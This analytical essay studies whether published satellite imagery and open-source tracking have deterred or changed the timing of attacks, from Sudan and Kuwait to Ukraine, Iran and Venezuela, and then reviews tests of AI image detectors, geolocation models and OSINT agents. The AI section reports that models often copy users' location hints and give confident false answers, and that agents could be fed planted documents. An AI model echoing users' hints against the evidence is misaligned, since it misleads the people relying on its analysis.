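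Attention without action may not deter anyone. Suppose a commander gains 1.5 points by attacking a village and would lose 3 points if punished. The attack is worthwhile unless the chance of punishment is at least 50%. If satellites record every attack but foreign governments punish only one in ten, the commander expects to lose 0.3 points to punishment, for a net gain of 1.2. More frequent images wouldn't change this. If the commander had expected the first published pictures to bring punishment and nothing happened, the project might have made the next attack more likely.

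Sudan is weak evidence about whether pictures deter attacks on a well-armed rival, because villagers who receive a warning can flee but can't defend themselves against tanks and bombers. In a crisis between two armed states, a state that sees its rival preparing can scatter its aircraft even if no other country responds. Sudan is better evidence about whether pictures persuade outsiders to intervene, and there the experience was discouraging.

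### A warning and an abduction

The Satellite Sentinel Project also tried to warn people in danger. At first it released its reports at about seven in the morning, East African time, through news bureaus in the region. Combatants could read them too, so the analysts had to consider what either side might do with the information. Brookings points out that if the analysts misjudged the direction of an attack, people might run straight into it. Volunteers, mostly Harvard undergraduates, did much of the work, with support from professional analysts.

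On 25 January 2012, the Satellite Sentinel Project published *Siege*, which warned that the Sudanese army was encircling the Kauda Valley in the Nuba Mountains, where rebels of the Sudan People's Liberation Movement-North were in control. The project's analysts had found newly raised roads leading into the mountains from government territory. In one area, road crews were within ten kilometres of finishing a route for heavy armour, according to the Enough Project's *Satellite Sentinel Project Press Release*.

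Three days later, rebels attacked a Chinese company's camp in South Kordofan. They seized 29 workers, who were reportedly building a road, and another 17 escaped, according to The World's *Chinese workers kidnapped by Sudan rebels in South Kordofan (UPDATES)*. The report had given the rebels a reason to care about road crews by describing the roads as preparations for an assault, but the timing alone does not show that it led them to the workers.

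But the rebels could easily have learned about the roads without satellite images. In October 2011, the state's governor, Ahmed Haroun, had said publicly that the road projects would be "the weapon for defeating the enemies". The rebels were already fighting the army in the state when they raided the camp, and people living nearby would have noticed a large construction crew.

The order of events is therefore weak evidence that the report caused the abduction. Stronger evidence would be testimony from the rebels that they had used the report, or proof that the captured men were working on one of the roads it described. Raymond and colleagues discuss the dangers of publicity in their 2013 assessment, but they don't mention the abduction. Early accounts of the raid were also unreliable. According to Sudan's state news agency, as relayed in AFP's *Sudan army frees 14 'kidnapped' Chinese* (2012),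 Haroun said the army had freed 14 of the workers. Chinese officials denied this.

If the report did play a part, publishing it a week later might not have protected the workers, because a road crew has to stay close to the road it is building.

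## Crises watched by outsiders, 1990 to 2026

Since 1990, outsiders have also published images and flight tracks during crises between states that had armies, unlike the villagers whom campaigners watched over in Sudan. These cases show who acted on the material, whether publishing it changed the timing of an attack, and whether the attacker still achieved surprise.

### Kuwait, 1990 to 1991

Before Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, it bought satellite pictures from the French company SPOT Image, according to McKinley's *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes*. The sharpest had a resolution of ten metres. Dehqanzada and Florini mention some evidence that the Iraqi military used the pictures to plan the attack.

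Within days of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, the satellite imagery company SPOT stopped selling images of the Gulf. Its board didn't want the public to think that SPOT made a business of following armies. But a SPOT executive said the company would have supplied Iraq if the American company that sold Landsat images had done so.

The refusal helped hide the coalition's main ground attack, which swung through the desert far west of Kuwait. In *Detecting Massed Troops with the French SPOT Satellites*, Gupta and Harris later examined an archived SPOT image of this desert from 29 January 1991. An American division with 25,000 soldiers and nearly 1,800 armoured vehicles had finished moving into position there the day before. The vehicles were too small to identify, but Gupta and Harris found about 30 new camps near one small town, new supply roads leading to the border and two firing ranges.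 The ground attack began four weeks later.

An Iraqi analyst could have learned from that image that a large force was gathering in the west, but not which force it was or when it would move. But Gupta and Harris knew where to look because they had a US Army map. Iraq would have needed nine images to cover the whole front, and a new set each time it wanted to check for changes. Coalition aircraft had also been bombing Iraq for almost two weeks, so even if Iraqi commanders had seen the danger, they might not have been able to move their divisions to meet it.

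Commercial images also caused a dispute about Iraq's own forces. In September 1990 the Pentagon estimated that as many as 250,000 Iraqi troops and 1,500 tanks were in Kuwait, and the US government cited a build-up near the Saudi border to justify sending American troops. ABC News bought Soviet commercial images of Kuwait taken on 13 September and saw no large force in them. The network didn't broadcast the images because they left out southern Kuwait, where the troops were supposed to be.

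The St. Petersburg Times, a Florida newspaper, bought the missing picture and one of Saudi Arabia for $1,560 each and hired two analysts to study them. Heller (1991) reported on 6 January, in *Public Doesn't Get Picture With Gulf Satellite Photos*, that neither analyst found a massive Iraqi force. One of them, Peter Zimmerman, saw nothing to suggest even 20% of the official number. The analysts could easily see American transport planes and a long line of fighters at a Saudi airport.

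The satellite couldn't resolve anything smaller than five metres, and the analysts conceded that the Iraqis might have dispersed or camouflaged themselves. Their best evidence was the wind-blown sand that lay across every Kuwaiti road to the border, in places for 30 metres or more. Tanks could have crossed it, but not the trucks that carry food and water for a large army. The Pentagon stood by its estimate and refused to show its evidence. After the war General Colin Powell, who had been chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acknowledged that there could have been far fewer Iraqi troops in Kuwait than the government had believed.

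Heller's article had called the photographs inconclusive, but twelve years after the invasion, as Washington argued for another war with Iraq, she called the official account "a pretty serious fib", according to Peterson's *In war, some facts less factual*. The photographs are good evidence against a force of 250,000, but they can't show whether officials lied or made a mistake.

The satellite pictures were almost four months old when the newspaper published them. More than 100,000 American troops were already in Saudi Arabia when the pictures were taken, so the article came too late to affect the decision to send those troops. Congress authorised the war six days after the article appeared, and the bombing began five days later. ABC could have raised the question in November, while the United Nations was still debating the use of force, but its editors had a sound reason to wait.

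### What outsiders could see around Ukraine

In spring 2021 Russia gathered perhaps 80,000 troops near Ukraine, and no invasion followed. That autumn, important units that had come to Belarus for an exercise stayed afterwards, along with large stocks of ammunition. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) traces the build-up from that point. American officials counted 70,000 troops in December and thought the number could reach 175,000. Early in 2022 Estonia's foreign intelligence service put the number above 150,000.

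Anyone could follow much of Russia's military buildup around Ukraine in early 2022. Payload's *OSINT Via Satellite* describes an image from the company Maxar of tents put up after 5 February about seven miles from the Ukrainian border, and others showing a new field hospital and a busy airfield in Belarus. Another company, Capella Space, supplied radar images showing Russian forces advancing under winter cloud. According to CSIS, a third company, BlackSky, changed the planned orbits of two satellites days before the invasion to give Ukraine more coverage.

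As The Intercept (2022) pointed out, Russia did little to hide these deployments. It wanted concessions from Ukraine and the West, and a visible army made its demands more threatening. President Vladimir Putin admitted that the troops were there and denied only that they would invade. We can therefore learn little from the pictures about how a government behaves when outsiders expose something it is trying to keep secret.

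The American and British governments published information that Russia wanted to hide. Their disclosures began in November 2021 and peaked between mid-January and mid-February 2022. They said that Russia was recruiting Ukrainian officials to take over Ukraine's government, and that saboteurs were preparing an incident to justify an invasion. In early February, American officials said that Russia planned to make a graphic film of a fake Ukrainian attack, according to The Moscow Times' *US Bares Intel on Russia in Risky Strategy to Prevent Ukraine Invasion*. On 18 February, President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade. On 23 February, his secretary of state said he expected Russia to attack the next day, which it did.

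*Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* notes that, apart from satellite images, most of these releases were statements without the underlying evidence. Outsiders could count the tents in the images but had to trust the governments' claims about Russia's plans. Several former intelligence officials told The Intercept that the United States had probably learned of the plans partly by intercepting Russian communications, since more and more people had to know about them as Putin issued his orders. Commercial satellites can't collect that kind of information.

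### Why many governments didn't believe the warnings

President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine and his closest advisers thought Putin was bluffing. French military intelligence expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost" for Russia, so it thought Putin would choose another option. Gustafson and colleagues report that the French service changed its mind only on the evening before the attack. Germany's foreign minister refused to believe the American warnings, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Ukraine for scheduled talks when the invasion began.

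These governments had seen the same pictures as Washington. Suppose, for illustration, that a build-up of this kind is four times as likely if an invasion is coming than if the troops are only a threat. An official who starts with a 40% expectation of war should raise it to 73% after seeing the pictures. One who thinks an invasion would be madness, and starts at 5%, should rise to 17%. Both have reasoned correctly, but their estimates are further apart than before they saw the pictures.

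The French correctly judged how much Russia would lose by invading, but they wrongly assumed that Putin had reached the same judgment. Earlier false alarms also made the warnings easier to doubt. The spring build-up had ended without an invasion, and officials had thought an attack likely on 20 January and then possible on 16 February. Many people also remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

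CSIS credits commercial images of the build-up with prompting Ukraine to prepare. Gustafson and colleagues describe a more reluctant government. The armed forces prepared, but their commander wanted to mobilise faster and met what he called political barriers. In January Zelensky asked Biden to "calm down the messaging" because talk of invasion was causing panic in the markets. He also feared that people would flee the country. Estimates put the economic damage to Ukraine from the warnings above $15 billion. A secret warning would have given his generals the same information without frightening investors.

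The warnings had more effect in other capitals. They strengthened the argument in London and Washington for sending Ukraine weapons, including anti-tank missiles that proved important. Huminski (2023), in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, credits the disclosures with helping to keep NATO united. It is hard to say how much publication contributed to these effects, because allied governments were also receiving more detailed intelligence in private.

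### Whether exposure delayed or changed the invasion

In January 2022, five weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, Gartzke and Early predicted in Good Authority that satellites would make an invasion harder. They reasoned that Russia couldn't surprise Ukraine, so it would need a very large force to win, and the size of that force "could give Putin pause".

Takagi, in *How the US Conquered Information Warfare in Ukraine with Open-Source Intelligence*, explains how the disclosures might at least have delayed the attack. If a government reveals a staged incident before it happens, the attacker has to take time to change its plans. On this view, the wrong forecasts could be signs of success, because Russia may have meant to attack on 16 February and held back once the date was public. But anyone can excuse a failed forecast this way. Historians would need Russian orders that set the earlier date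 to tell a successful warning from a mistaken one.

Other explanations fit the timing at least as well. Estonian intelligence expected Russian forces to be ready from the second half of February, so they were probably still preparing on 20 January. The Beijing Winter Olympics ended on 20 February, and journalists learned of a Western intelligence report that China had asked Russia to wait until then. In March 2022 Ukraine's military published papers it said it had captured from a Russian marine unit. The papers carried an approval date of 18 January and scheduled the operation for 20 February to 6 March. If they are genuine, Washington's disclosures after 18 January delayed the attack by four days at most.

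There is better evidence that the disclosures undermined Russia's pretext. A person familiar with the policy said in Stars and Stripes' *Intelligence community made right call on Russia invasion* (2022) that its main aim was to make people sceptical of staged incidents when they happened. Parakilas (2022), in *Ukraine*, thought the releases had weakened the effect of Russia's attempts to manufacture a justification. Senator Mark Warner, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the same point in NBC Washington's *US Intel Predicted, Openly Shared Many of Russia's Invasion Plans*. When Russia announced in mid-February that its troops were withdrawing, NATO's secretary-general used commercial images to show that they weren't.

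Russia's military plan seems to have changed very little. Its forces took the routes shown on a map that Britain's defence ministry had published before the invasion. Russia still achieved some surprise, because Ukrainian officials had already concluded that the main attack would come in the eastern Donbas region, where fighting had continued since 2014. They thought the forces north of Kyiv were a diversion, too weak to take the city and facing terrain that didn't suit an offensive. Russian troops there outnumbered the defenders by 12 to 1 at first, and an airborne assault surprised the Ukrainians at Hostomel airport, just outside the capital.

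Russia invaded despite the exposure because its leaders thought they could win without surprise. American officials believed that Russia expected to take Kyiv within 72 hours, and some Russian soldiers packed dress uniforms for a victory parade. An attacker that needs surprise may give up when its plan is exposed, but one that expects the defenders to collapse has no reason to. Gustafson and colleagues conclude that published intelligence can never be part of a strategy to deter an attack, but one failure to deter a leader who badly misjudged his opponent isn't enough evidence for that.

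The case also provides no evidence about whether exposure makes a threatened state attack first. Ukraine could not have destroyed the Russian army by striking first, and some Ukrainian leaders didn't expect an invasion.

### India and Pakistan, 2019 and 2025

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and each can bomb the other's airfields. In crises between them, outsiders mostly published pictures of sites that had already been hit.

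On 26 February 2019, twelve days after a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, Indian jets struck near the Pakistani town of Balakot. India said it had killed a very large number of militants at a training camp, while Pakistan said the bombs had landed in empty woodland. The next day Pakistan launched its own air strikes, shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot, whom it released on 1 March.

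By then independent researchers had begun publishing satellite images that showed no obvious damage to the camp's buildings. On 6 March Reuters published a sharper image, taken two days earlier, showing the buildings still standing. The images contradicted India's account, although they couldn't prove that nobody had died. They came too late to influence Pakistan's retaliation, and India didn't withdraw its claim.

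That delay may have helped both governments avoid escalating further. India's could tell its voters that it had punished the militants, while Pakistan's could say that India had missed. If a website had shown the undamaged buildings within an hour, Indian leaders might have faced demands to strike again, but Pakistani leaders might have felt less need to retaliate. Nobody can tell from this crisis which effect would have been stronger.

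The fighting in 2025 was heavier. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April, India struck nine sites on 7 May. India and Pakistan attacked each other with drones and missiles, and on 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, near the army's headquarters. A ceasefire took effect that day. Images released over the following days confirmed damage at the Pakistani bases, though less than some Indian accounts had suggested. Pakistan said it had destroyed the Indian airfield at Udhampur, but a picture from 12 May showed no clear damage there.

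Satellites were much less useful for settling the dispute about aircraft, because a wreck scattered across farmland is much harder to find from orbit than a hole in a runway. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian jets. India acknowledged some losses three weeks later without giving a number.

After the ceasefire, social media users also claimed that Indian bombs had hit a nuclear weapons storage site in the Kirana Hills, near the air base at Sargodha, and caused a radiation leak. On 12 May an Indian air marshal denied that India had struck the hills, and the International Atomic Energy Agency then said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation. In July the image analyst Damien Symon pointed out what he considered an impact mark on the hills in a picture from June, but the mark doesn't show what lies beneath it or whether anyone aimed there.

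The rumour did no visible harm, but it came a couple of days after the fighting ended. Had it spread on the night of 9 May, Pakistani commanders would have had to wonder whether India was trying to destroy their nuclear weapons. Their own staff could have checked the site, but Indian commanders couldn't have been sure what Pakistan believed, and might have feared that Pakistan would use the weapons before it lost them.

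In both crises, the exchange of strikes lasted only a few days, and the pictures that settled arguments appeared afterwards. With faster software, some of those pictures, and some of the mistakes, would probably appear during the fighting.

### Bombers that flew the wrong way

In March 2022, in remarks reported by SpaceNews, Colonel Benjamin Ogden of the US Army War College said that surprise on the battlefield was now "impossible" because anyone could buy images. He said armies would therefore need to practise deception. Events since then have supported his point about deception better than his claim about surprise.

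On 8 January 2020 Iran fired missiles at Ain al-Asad, an Iraqi air base that housed American troops. General Kenneth McKenzie, the American commander in the region, later said that he had known which commercial images Iran was buying as it bought them. He waited until Iran had bought its last picture of the day and then moved aircraft and troops off the base, so the picture, though accurate when taken, was out of date when the missiles landed. The missiles hit nothing of high value, according to Iran Times (2021). The account of the images is McKenzie's own, and Iran had bought them privately, but the episode shows how an army can use its enemy's trust in recent images.

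Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and public debate centred on whether President Trump would join in. Only the American B-2 stealth bomber could carry the bombs most likely to reach Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain. On 19 June Trump said he would decide within two weeks.

Two days later flight trackers noticed B-2s and refuelling tankers heading west from the United States across the Pacific, and news outlets reported that bombers were on their way to Guam. Seven other B-2s were flying east with almost no radio contact. Early on 22 June they bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterwards that the westbound aircraft had been decoys and that very few people had known about the plan. He said Iran's fighters hadn't taken off and that he knew of no shots fired at the bombers on their way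 in.

The flight trackers had accurately reported the aircraft they could see and the direction they were flying. They could not see the other seven bombers, and reporters drew a reasonable conclusion from the visible half of the operation. More tracking websites wouldn't have helped, because they would all have shown the same tankers. The trackers' audience was useful to the planners, who could expect a public report of bombers near Hawaii to reach Tehran within hours.

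It is less clear that the decoys made a difference. Israeli strikes had already destroyed much of Iran's air defence, and Iran might not have stopped the bombers even with a warning. Iran also apparently expected someone to bomb Fordow. Images that Maxar released after the attack showed trucks lined up outside the plant two and three days beforehand. The decoys could at most have misled Iran about the timing.

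### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

The American build-up around Venezuela was public from the start. Warships arrived in the Caribbean from August 2025, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford joined them in November. Trump threatened strikes on land. On 3 January 2026 American aircraft bombed air defences and other targets around Caracas, while special forces seized President Nicolás Maduro and took him out of the country.

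Two Chinese companies that track US forces say they followed American military activity before the US raid in Venezuela. MizarVision claims on its website that it followed the escalation "months in advance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Jing'an Technology claims to have tracked B-52 bombers on patrol near Venezuela in October. Yet the raid reportedly caught Beijing off guard, and a Chinese envoy had met Maduro in Caracas only hours before it. Analysts told the newspaper that Beijing's surprise was a reason to doubt the companies' abilities. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suggested that Chinese intelligence now felt under pressure and that advertising what the companies could see was one way to respond.

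The companies' claims are compatible with Beijing's surprise. Ships are easy to follow for months when their owner wants everyone to see them, and newspapers followed them too. MizarVision could be said to have warned of the raid only if it had published a likely date or target beforehand. The company made its claim on its website after the raid, to attract customers.

The raid came seven weeks after the carrier arrived in the Caribbean. A website that marked the region as ready for a strike on each of those days would have been correct about the forces, but its readers could not have distinguished 2 January from any other day. Trump said the operation had waited several days for better weather, so even someone who knew about the plan could have got the date wrong.

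Nothing suggests that publicity changed when the United States acted. The visible fleet put pressure on Maduro, and he had months to prepare for an attack of some kind. The planners had to keep secret only his location that night and when the helicopters would arrive.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares what outsiders saw and predicted before three of the attacks.

| Attack | Forces | Decision to attack | Date | Place |
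|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2022 | Seen for months | Washington and London were right; Kyiv, Paris and Berlin were wrong | Wrong twice, then right | London was right; Kyiv expected the Donbas |
| Iran, 2025 | Decoys seen, attacking bombers missed | Widely discussed, not known | Missed | Fordow widely expected |
| Venezuela, 2026 | Seen for months | Threatened in public, not known | Missed | Raid on Maduro missed |

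Outsiders saw large, slow deployments well, but they were worse at judging intent and usually failed to predict the date of an attack. The target was easier to predict in some cases than in others. It was easy to guess that a bomber built for deep targets might go to Fordow, but the fleet off Venezuela could have attacked ports, airfields or drug laboratories, or not attacked at all. The US government did judge Putin's intentions correctly, but it relied on secret intelligence.

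The date of an attack is hard to predict because the final order can come late. Gustafson and colleagues cite the warning specialist Cynthia Grabo, who observed that once troops are in position, a government can usually give the order to attack a few hours ahead. Douglas Nicoll, a British official, found that planning and training could take up to a year, while the final stage might be quite short. Satellites have months to photograph the preparations, but there may be no visible sign of the date before the order is given. Better software can shorten the time between an image and its publication, but it can't detect a decision the government hasn't made.

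There is no good evidence that publication by outsiders changed when an attack came in any of the six crises, but six is a small basis for a general rule. Even if the six had been drawn at random, this result would be compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with publication changing the timing in as many as 39% of crises. The sample is not random, because these crises are well known for the force used in all of them, and it leaves out any attack that a government cancelled because it expected exposure. The decoy flights and the capture of Maduro are included because the attacks still came as a surprise. A list of attacks that failed because somebody noticed them would give the opposite impression.

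The cases are also poor tests of preemption. Ukraine and Venezuela couldn't have disarmed their attackers by striking first, and Iran had little chance of reaching bombers based in Missouri. India and Pakistan most closely resemble the two states with bombers on open airfields, but the most informative pictures of their conflict appeared after the shooting had stopped.

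## Tests of what AI systems can find, get wrong and fabricate

In most of the crises since 1990, people found the tents and tankers in the pictures. Software can now do much of that work in minutes, and its mistakes can reach the public just as quickly. How much an automated alarm should worry a government depends on how accurate the system is, how rare real attack preparations are, and whether someone forged the picture.

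### Finding objects and changes in satellite images

To build an object detector, developers start with images in which people have drawn a box around each aircraft, ship or vehicle and labelled it. They train a neural network, a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers, to draw the same boxes. Whenever its boxes differ from the human ones, the training procedure changes the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. The finished detector draws boxes on new images and gives each box a label and a score between 0 and 1. Its operator ignores any box that scores below a chosen threshold.

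Suppose an airfield holds 40 aircraft. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, a detector might draw 32 boxes, 31 of them around real aircraft. It has found 78% of the aircraft (its recall), and 97% of its boxes are right (its precision). With a threshold of 0.4, it might draw 44 boxes, 38 of them right, so recall rises to 95% and precision falls to 86%. The second count is closer to the true number of aircraft, but six of its boxes are around fuel trucks or shadows.

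Newcomers can use some images that others have already labelled. *RRS-10K* (2026), a test of how well models interpret rare satellite images, cites collections for recognising military aircraft, ships and military vehicles.

Aircraft on open tarmac are among the easier targets. *Efficient Few-Shot Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) describes a test on 103 high-resolution images, in clear and deliberately degraded versions. A detector called YOLO drew boxes around the aircraft, and language models, including ChatGPT-4o, then counted the aircraft with the help of the boxes. YOLO found nearly all the aircraft, with only slightly more false boxes at its most sensitive settings. But the test was small, and vehicles hidden under nets or trees would be much harder to find.

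General-purpose models have done less well. *OmniEarth* (March 2026) tested 19 vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, on 28 tasks that included counting objects and comparing images over time. It used 9,295 images and 44,210 questions and instructions that people had checked. The models had trouble with fine detail, reasoning and robustness. Fine detail matters in military images because it can be all that distinguishes a tanker from an airliner. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

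Vision-language models are attractive because they are flexible. In 2023, according to The New Atlantis' *The Open Sky*, researchers had to train a separate model on large amounts of data for each new task, whereas a vision-language model can take a new question in plain words.

Change detection compares two images of the same place. The software first lines them up so that each runway is in the same position in both. The crudest method then subtracts one image from the other, but longer shadows, fresh snow or a different camera angle will all register as changes. A better method runs an object detector on both images and compares the results. Reuters' reporters did this by eye with images of Prince Sultan Airbase. Software can repeat the comparison for hundreds of bases, but it needs a long record of each base to determine whether 16 extra aircraft are unusual there. It will also miss any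 aircraft that landed and left between the two images.

### Locating photographs

Soldiers and bystanders also post photographs from the ground, and before using one, an analyst must work out where it was taken. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested recent general-purpose models on this task. Gemini-3.8-Flash named the right country for 66.4% of 5,000 street-level photographs, and GPT-6.1-Sol for 57.9%. On 4,536 photographs from Flickr, Gemini placed 24.3% within a kilometre of the true location, and GPT placed 17.2%. *SpotAgent* (2026), a system built for this task, placed 14.1% within a kilometre and 40.4% within 25 kilometres, though on a different set of photographs.

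Specialised programs had appeared to do better. One, PLONK, named the right country for 73.6% of the street-level photographs. But Jiang and colleagues found that 98% of the photographs in the full test set came from photographers whose other pictures were in the training data. When they made sure that no photographer had pictures in both sets, PLONK's score fell to 46.9%. Removing the same number of pictures at random made almost no difference. The program had partly learned to recognise who took a picture instead of where it was taken, perhaps from the camera and shooting habits. A military detector could similarly look better than it is if its developers test it on the airbases they used to train it.

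*GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) showed five models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, photographs from 30 cities and asked whether each was taken within 150 metres of a named place. None of the models could reliably tell the right place from one a street or two away. When they accepted a false location, they gave a confidence of at least 0.8 in 83.8% of cases, so an editor couldn't remove most of these mistakes by discarding low-confidence answers.

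An editor can also ask for the reasons behind a claimed location. *GeoRC* (2026) compared models with three champion players of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a photograph was taken. The players were much better than the models at citing evidence that someone else could check, such as vegetation or architecture, though the gap in accuracy may be small. The best model tested, GPT-4.1, is more than a year old.

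### Agents that search, check and write

An OSINT agent is a language model that can use other software. It chooses what information to look for, runs a search or another tool, and uses the result to choose its next step, until it has enough to write a report. An agent asked whether bombers have left a base might search flight-tracking data and find nothing because the crews had switched off their transponders. It could then fetch a new satellite image, run an aircraft detector, compare the count with last week's, search local social media and write a summary with links. If the detector misidentified six fuel trucks as bombers, every later step could build on that mistake, and the summary might give reasons for an arrival of bombers that never happened.

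*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of such systems, many of them about cyberattacks. In one test, GPT-4o answered 91% of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, against an average of 72% for human experts. Another test was based on the work of real analysts, who sort incoming reports, research the important ones and write up what they find. No model met the analysts' standards for describing complex attackers or for report quality. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models would probably do better on both tests, but the contrast shows how much the choice of test can exaggerate a system's abilities.

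More than twenty of the studies mention hallucination, the tendency of language models to state things that their sources don't support, as a concern. Only one measured an OSINT system's hallucination rate from start to finish. The rate was 4%, under conditions that Palmieri and colleagues call favourable and impossible to reproduce. Even that rate could matter in a long report. If each of 40 statements independently had a 4% chance of being false, about 80% of such reports would contain at least one false statement.

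The agents in the survey also faced no opponent, whereas a government preparing an attack might well plant false documents for such agents to find. Palmieri and colleagues recommend that software collect and sort material while analysts check it and write the reports.

### Machine-made reports and amateur dashboards

Frank Whitworth, the NGA's director, said in remarks quoted by Freedberg (2025) that the agency labels its machine-made reports because combat commanders, the defence secretary and the president need to know that no person has handled them. According to Breaking Defense, he suggested that the NGA was the first of the 18 American intelligence agencies to use such a warning routinely.

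The agency also buys analysis from companies. Sandra Auchter, who runs its commercial operations, said 85% to 90% of the contracts awarded so far under its Luno programme used some form of AI, according to Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA's Commercial Chief Says*. Markham, an NGA official, says the aim is to get some information to analysts in minutes instead of hours, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Whitworth also reported that key publication rates had risen nearly eightfold in three years, according to NGA's *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025). These figures measure speed and volume, but they do not measure how often the reports were right.

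The next step may be to eliminate the written report. A speaker named Dr. Hall, quoted in USGIF's *GEOINTeraction Tuesday*, wants intelligence to go directly into digital command systems in machine-readable form. He would use ordinary automation for this, because it gives the same output every time and AI may not. But the automation would also pass on errors in the intelligence, such as a mislabelled aircraft.

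Hobbyists built their own versions during the 2026 Iran war. On one Friday in March, Forster found more than 3,200 people watching Monitor the Situation, a website that an employee of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had helped create. Its map showed frigates around Cyprus, military aircraft heading for the Gulf and a pin for unconfirmed reports of a drone strike on Dubai. The news site Indicator later noted that people with no coding skills had made many of the 38 dashboards Silverman reviewed. People like this can ask an AI tool for a "threat level" without knowing how to test it.

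*Two Paradigms of Open-Source Use* (Britovšek, 2026) distinguishes this kind of monitoring from open-source investigation. Investigators try to establish who did something and may take weeks to gather evidence that others can inspect, while monitors look for what has changed in the last hour, with less time to check and a greater risk of noise and overreaction. Britovšek also warns that most of what is known about the dashboards' abilities comes from their own publicity.

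### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if it looks for something very rare. Suppose software watches airfields and ports, and one site-week (one site watched for one week) in 1,000 holds real attack preparations. The software catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm in 2% of the rest. Over 100,000 site-weeks, the results would look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
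|---|---|---|---|
| Real preparations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No preparations | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms (about 4.5%) are right. A website monitoring 500 sites would publish about ten false alarms a week.

Catching every real case would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 4.8%. Cutting false alarms from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 32%, so a developer who wants believable alarms should work on the false ones first. That is hard for a publisher who competes for attention, since people have little reason to visit a website that reports nothing for months.

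The same alarm is more credible in a crisis. If one site-week in 20 held real preparations, an alarm would be right 71% of the time. But frightened armies also scatter aircraft and load weapons as a precaution. If such precautions raised the false-alarm rate to 20%, an alarm would again be right only 20% of the time.

In the table, attack preparations are under way in only about one in 20,000 site-weeks without an alarm, which makes the absence of an alarm look very reassuring. This holds only if attackers don't adapt. If they learned to hide well enough that the software caught 30% of preparations instead of 95%, the absence of an alarm would lower the risk only from 0.1% to 0.07%.

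### When a second source helps

Before any alarm, the odds of real preparations are 1 to 999. The system raises an alarm in 95% of cases where preparations are real and 2% where they are not, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 47.5, to about 1 to 21. If a second, equally accurate system independently raises an alarm, the odds rise by the same factor to about 2.3 to 1, a 69% chance that preparations are real. But both systems raise an alarm in only about 90% of cases where preparations are real, so requiring two alarms misses more of them than relying on one.

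The improvement mostly disappears if the second system sometimes copies the first. In this table, the second system repeats the first system's answer in a certain share of cases and judges the rest independently.

| Share of answers copied | Chance that two alarms are right |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 8% |
| All | 4.5% |

In the earlier game between states A and B, if A has no time to scatter its aircraft, it does better to attack once it puts the chance of B attacking above one third. A single alarm, interpreted correctly, leaves A's estimate far below that threshold. Two alarms that A wrongly treats as independent would push the estimate well above it, even though the second may have added no information.

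Language models readily copy hints from users. Zhang and Wang also showed models a photograph with a true but vague hint, "I took this photo near" a named place. Depending on the model, 12% to 42% of the answers gave that place as the location. At sites where the pictures offered few clues, the typical error was as large as the distance between the true location and the place in the hint, as if the models had answered with the hint. Warning the models that the user might be mistaken helped only where the pictures were clear. A second model that receives an image with the first model's caption attached may therefore confirm the caption most often when the image is poor and a check matters most.

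Dashboards can also copy from sources that they influence. Forster notes that some display live odds from prediction markets, where people bet on events such as the fall of Iran's leader. Some of those bettors presumably watch the dashboards, so a false report of a strike could move the odds, and the dashboards would then show the new odds as further evidence.

AI systems that don't communicate with each other can still make the same error if they rely on the same faulty source. On 28 February 2026, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to the Arms Control Association, a preliminary military assessment found that US intelligence maps didn't show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Whether AI played any role is unclear, and officials told The New York Times that new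 technology was unlikely to be the cause. But any system that relied on those maps would have classified the school as a military building.

A second source is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the first. The satellite company Vantor, formerly Maxar, is supplying the US Navy with software that looks for ships hiding their positions. The system combines radar images, optical images and the ships' own AIS broadcasts (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. Navy, Quad partners move to ‘fingerprint’ dark fleets in the Pacific*). A captain can switch off or fake a broadcast, but radar will still show the ship. Vantor's account includes no accuracy figures.

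However, different sensors can't prevent false alarms caused by military exercises. If half of the 1,998 false alarms came from real manoeuvres that any sensor would detect, an independent second system would confirm all of those and remove nearly all the others. When both systems raised an alarm, they would be right only 8% of the time. Both would have counted the aircraft correctly, but someone would still have to find out what the aircraft were for, perhaps from an intercepted order or a telephone call to the other government.

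### Forged satellite images

An image can also show something that never existed. Russia published faked satellite images about the downing of a Malaysian airliner in 2014, and more fakes appeared during the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found such fakes far more widespread in the Iran war, partly because anyone can now take a real picture from Google Earth and have an AI tool add craters or smoke.

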